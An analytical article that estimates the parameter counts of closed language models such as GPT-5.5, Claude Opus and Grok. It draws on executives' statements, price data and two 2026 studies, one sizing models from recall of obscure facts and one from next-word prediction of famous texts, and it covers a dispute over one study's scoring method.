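Musk may have good information, since researchers move between the leading companies and talk to one another. SpaceX also leases computing capacity to Anthropic, as Axios reported in July, but the number of chips a customer rents is weak evidence of the size of the models running on them. Musk had a motive to quote large numbers, because Grok was running on a model with half a trillion parameters at the time and would look more efficient if Claude were much bigger.

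The figure of 5 trillion parameters for Opus is possible but a little high for the hardware that Nesov thinks Anthropic was using. At 8 bits per parameter, the model would fill 5 of the 6 terabytes of memory in a Trainium 2 Ultra system and leave little room for conversations. At 4 bits it would fit easily. Its price is also consistent with that size, since in July Opus 4.8 cost about four times as much per output token as Grok 4.5, which has 1.5 trillion parameters. I would treat Musk's figures as an informed rival's guess and give them much less weight than what he says about Grok. Model size can also be estimated separately from how many obscure questions a model answers correctly.

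### Erdil's forecast

Erdil expected models to stop shrinking. He argued that the change in training recipes could happen only once, that demand was unlikely to jump so suddenly again, and that better hardware would make large models cheaper to run. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

xAI's models passed that mark, with 3 trillion parameters against 1.8 trillion. Claude Opus and Gemini probably did too, if Nesov is right about their successors. OpenAI is the doubtful case. It released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that summer, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from a newsletter about AI, reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 took less computation to pretrain than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was short of chips, and reasoning training offered a cheaper way to improve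 its models.

Training computation can't settle the question, because it is a poor guide to parameter count. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took about 22 times as much computation to train as GPT-4, yet by Musk's figure it has only 1.7 times as many parameters. A model could take more computation to train than GPT-4 and still be smaller. Erdil's forecast was probably right, but of these developers, only xAI has disclosed a size that supports it.

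He also gave a 60% chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation arrived, a period that runs into 2028. A Grok 5 with 10 trillion parameters would be only 3.3 times as large as Grok 3.

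## Closed models sized from how many facts they know

In 2026, two researchers estimated the sizes of closed models from their knowledge of obscure facts. Unlike estimates from price and speed, this method doesn't require guesses about an operator's chips, software or profit margin.

### Why rare facts indicate size

A model can work out a sum, but it has to guess the year a small museum opened unless training stored that year in its parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calculates how much storage such a fact needs. If the museum could plausibly have opened in any of about 500 years, identifying the right one takes about 9 bits, because nine yes-or-no choices distinguish 512 possibilities. Earlier experiments found that language models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so one founding year takes up roughly two to five parameters.

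The number of facts a model knows therefore sets a minimum for its parameter count. Nobody can count all the facts a model knows, so researchers ask it a sample of questions and compare its score with those of open models whose sizes are public. Scores rise with size because almost any model learns a fact that appears thousands of times in its training text, but only a large one is likely to retain a fact that appears a few times.

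The comparison assumes that the closed and open models learned from similar kinds of text. A large model trained mainly on code and artificial reasoning problems would look smaller than it is.

### Li's test

Bojie Li of Pine AI assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, 200 in each. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones. Another 557 came from the public database Wikidata, 345 are about the work of individual computer scientists, and the other 97 are mostly handwritten. The tiers are based on six reference models of increasing ability. A question belongs to the tier of the weakest model that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier holds questions that none of them could answer.

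| Tier | Weakest reference model to answer | Example | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 99% | 94% |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 96% | 81% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 95% | 41% |
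| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unknown) | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 67% | 13% |
| 7 | none | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies | 20% | 5% |
| Average | | | 82.6% | 61.9% |

Li then took 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line to their average scores against the logarithm of their size. The line has an R² of 0.91, which means that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. With N as the total parameter count in billions, it is:

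score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log10(N)

Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points. Running the formula backwards gives a size for a closed model:

N = 10^((score − 0.242) / 0.159)

For GPT-5.5, the formula gives an exponent of (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67, or about 4.7 trillion parameters. For Claude Opus 4.8, it gives 2.37, or about 0.24 trillion. The scores differ by 20.7 points, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 10^(20.7 / 15.9) = 10^1.30, or about 20, times as large.

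A change of one percentage point in score, about 13 questions, changes the size estimate by 16%. Li's 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 either side of the estimate, which for GPT-5.5 gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. When Li estimated each open model's size using only the other open models, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size.

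Ordinary benchmarks are worse for estimating a model's size because developers keep getting more reasoning ability out of the same number of parameters. At a fixed size, open models gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. On Li's questions they gained about 0.1 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An open model from 2024 can therefore still help estimate the size of a closed model from 2026.

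### Total and active parameters

Factual recall follows total parameters more closely than active ones. Among the 41 MoE models in Li's calibration, the R² is 0.67 for total parameters and 0.41 for active parameters. A likely reason is that training spreads facts across all the experts, including those not used for a given token. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a separate study of factual recall, is consistent with this. Its fit between model size and recall has an R² of 0.79 for 16 dense models and remains fairly good, at 0.71, for 28 models that include MoE models plotted by total size.

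The gap between the R² values of 0.67 and 0.41 somewhat overstates the advantage of total over active parameters. Most of the MoE models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range of sizes tends to lower R². Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan, who checked the first version of Li's work, noted that the typical error in estimating a model's size was only about 13% larger with active parameters. Even so, a recall test is better suited to estimating total size than to estimating price or speed, which depend heavily on the active count.

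### Why Claude Opus 4.8 scored low

Li's scoring gives no credit for "I don't know" and doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model that declines to answer when unsure scores lower than one that knows as much but guesses. Anthropic's recent models decline often. In the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% overall and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, so the formula gives an estimate about 22 times larger for the older model.

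The estimates also fall across the Opus series. Without extended reasoning, they are about 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6, 0.54 trillion for Opus 4.7 and 0.24 trillion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and treats the figures as lower bounds. He can't prove that the later models could correctly answer the questions they refuse, but the high price of Opus 4.8 supports his explanation.

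Refusals can cause errors much larger than the stated interval. For Opus 4.8, the interval is 0.07 to 0.75 trillion parameters, and the true size could easily be higher. Li excluded open models from the calibration if they refused excessively or if later training had damaged them. Nobody can screen closed models this way, because spotting the problem requires knowing the model's true size. Hermes 3, for example, is built on Llama 3.1 and has 405 billion parameters, but its score implies 22 billion.

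Taking points off for wrong answers would favour cautious models. With a penalty of two points per wrong answer, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 0.54 to 1.5 trillion parameters, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. This reverses the order of the two models. The line fits the open models about equally well under both rules, so they provide little guidance on which rule to use for closed models.

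### The dispute over GPT-5.5

Li's first version appeared in April 2026 and estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. A dispute over it centred on the scoring rule, which subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Sturgeon and Chan reran the code and found that it also raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not.

This floor inflated the largest estimates. Small models guess wrongly on most hard questions, so without a floor their scores in the hard tiers would be well below zero. Raising those scores to zero narrowed the gap between small and large models and flattened the fitted line. In Li's later test of the same penalty, a tenfold increase in size adds 16.5 points with the floor and 29.5 without it. So a ten-point lead implies a model four times as large with the floor, but about twice as large without it.

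Sturgeon and Chan also removed 131 questions that they considered ambiguous or wrong, many of them about computer scientists who share a name with another researcher. With both changes, their estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters. They presented this as evidence that the method's results depend too much on how the researcher sets it up, not as the model's true size.

| Version | Wrong answers | Floor at zero | Questions removed | GPT-5.5 (trillions) | 90% interval (trillions) |
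|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | −1 | yes | 0 | 9.7 | 3.2 to 29 |
| Sturgeon and Chan | −1 | no | 131 | 1.5 | 0.26 to 8.3 |
| Li, revised version | 0 | no effect | 89 | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |

Li accepted the criticism and replied that an AI agent had produced the study in about four days without outside review, that he should have reported a range, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. In the revised paper, he dropped the penalty, so no score can be negative and the floor no longer has any effect. He also removed 89 ambiguous questions, gave intervals for every closed model and showed how the estimates change under other scoring rules.

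The revised estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 is still uncertain. Deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, with no floor, fits the open models slightly better (R² of 0.93) and gives 3.0 trillion. When Li applied the revision's no-penalty rule to the first version's data, the estimate was 7.6 trillion. Removing the ambiguous questions explains little of the drop from 7.6 to 4.7 trillion, since Li found that it changed the top estimates by less than 5%. Dropping the penalty also made the test harsher on models that refuse to answer. In the three hardest tiers, 43% of the questions are still about computer scientists.

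Both sides agree that factual recall rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, that recall at a fixed size has not improved over time, and that the basic idea of estimating size from recall is sound. They also agree that the method can't yet give an exact size for a closed model. For GPT-5.5, it supports a size in the low trillions of parameters but can't distinguish 2 trillion from 6 trillion.

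### Predicting the next word of famous texts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tests models on well-known passages instead of obscure questions. Nikolić gives each model fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asks for the next word. Nearly every developer's training data includes these texts, often many times, so differences in accuracy should come mainly from how much a model can memorise. Each model answers 123,000 queries, including some on four obscure texts to measure how well it predicts words it has not memorised.

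A statistical procedure condenses the results into one index, z. Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters:

size in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

Each extra unit of z multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. When Nikolić left out each dense model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. Nikolić therefore uses half the estimate as a lower bound. A second lower bound is the size of the largest dense model that the closed model beats by a statistically significant margin, and Nikolić reports whichever bound is higher.

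For Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives an estimate of 866 billion parameters. Half of that is 433 billion, which is the reported bound because it is larger than the 405 billion parameters of a dense model that Opus beats. For GPT-5.4, half the estimate is only 81 billion, so the bound is instead 111 billion, the size of a dense model it beats.

MoE models don't fit the curve for dense models, so for them the method gives only a minimum size. Nikolić tested 16 open MoE models and reports that every minimum was below the true size, ranging from 11% to 86% of it. The 86% figure is doubtful because the paper lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 × 22. The model is built on Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion because its experts share the attention layers. Nikolić's minimum of 151 billion would then be slightly too high.

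If closed models are also MoE models, the bounds barely constrain their size. Applying the reported 11% to 86% to Claude Opus 4.6 would give a range of 0.5 to 3.9 trillion parameters, and Nikolić found no consistent multiplier that would narrow it.

The bounds are more useful as a check on Li's results, because models are less likely to refuse the next-word test. Li's scores fall from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, while Nikolić's bounds rise from 35 to 49 billion parameters. This is consistent with the view that Anthropic's newer models answer more cautiously and aren't smaller. The two methods also rank GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 differently. Li's estimate is higher for GPT-4.1, but Nikolić's curve puts it at about a seventh the size of Opus 4.6. Training that discourages a model from reciting books would lower its result on Nikolić's test, so this difference doesn't show that OpenAI's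 models are small.

### Comparison with stated sizes

Other sources give sizes for a few closed models, which allows a rough test of Li's method. The Grok and Claude figures below come from Musk, and the GPT-4 figure comes from the leaked SemiAnalysis report. Li gives no estimate for GPT-4, so the table's estimate comes from applying his formula to the model's score of 68.6%.

| Model | Li's estimate (trillions) | 90% interval (trillions) | Stated or reported size (trillions) |
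|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 2.1 | 0.64 to 6.6 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 | 0.62 to 6.3 | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.69 | 0.22 to 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.19 to 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.50 to 5.1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.24 to 2.5 | 1 |

The Grok figures are the best test of Li's estimates because they come from the models' owner. The estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of all three figures. They also show Grok shrinking between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, but by a factor of about three, compared with six in Musk's figures. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because all three models come from one developer and two are the same size.

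The other three comparisons are weaker. Musk was guessing about a rival's models and did not say which versions of Claude he meant. His figure for Opus is barely inside Li's interval for Opus 4.6, although the model could be larger than estimated if refusals lowered its score. GPT-4's score implies a size only about a third of the reported one. Each interval spans a factor of ten, so a stated size can fall inside it and still be far from the estimate.

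Erdil estimated from price and speed that GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two. The model's score on Li's test of factual recall implies about 390 billion, and Nikolić's lower bound, based on next-word prediction, is 111 billion. These results are compatible, but they don't establish how much OpenAI's models shrank after GPT-4. Erdil's estimate is about a ninth of GPT-4's reported size, while Li's formula, applied to both models, implies that GPT-4o is more than half as large as GPT-4.

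### Few open models above 1 trillion parameters

Li's estimates are least certain for the largest closed models. The biggest open models in his calibration are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the Kimi K2 models, with about 1 trillion. His estimates of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 and 3.0 trillion for Gemini 2.5 Pro all assume that the line stays straight well beyond that range. Fitting the line to MoE models alone would raise the GPT-5.5 estimate to 5.5 trillion. Li excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the reference models, because a question entered the sixth tier only if Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered it correctly, which guarantees it a high score there.

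The line works fairly well at about 1 trillion parameters, where Li's estimates for four Kimi models of that size range from 0.7 to 1.4 trillion. The line works less well for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Li estimates at 2.2 trillion when it reasons before answering and 0.18 trillion when it doesn't. Without reasoning, Li's estimate for the much smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, is 1.5 trillion, about eight times the estimate for V4-Pro.

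Adding Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI lists at 2.8 trillion parameters, would extend the calibration. In mid-July it still stopped at 1.6 trillion on the project's code page, Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026). The page also listed a second version of the estimator, designed to be harder for a model's operator to manipulate. No one appears to have rerun the test since then with K3 or later closed models. Li's formula predicts a score of about 79% for K3, so running it would directly test the method at the sizes that matter most.
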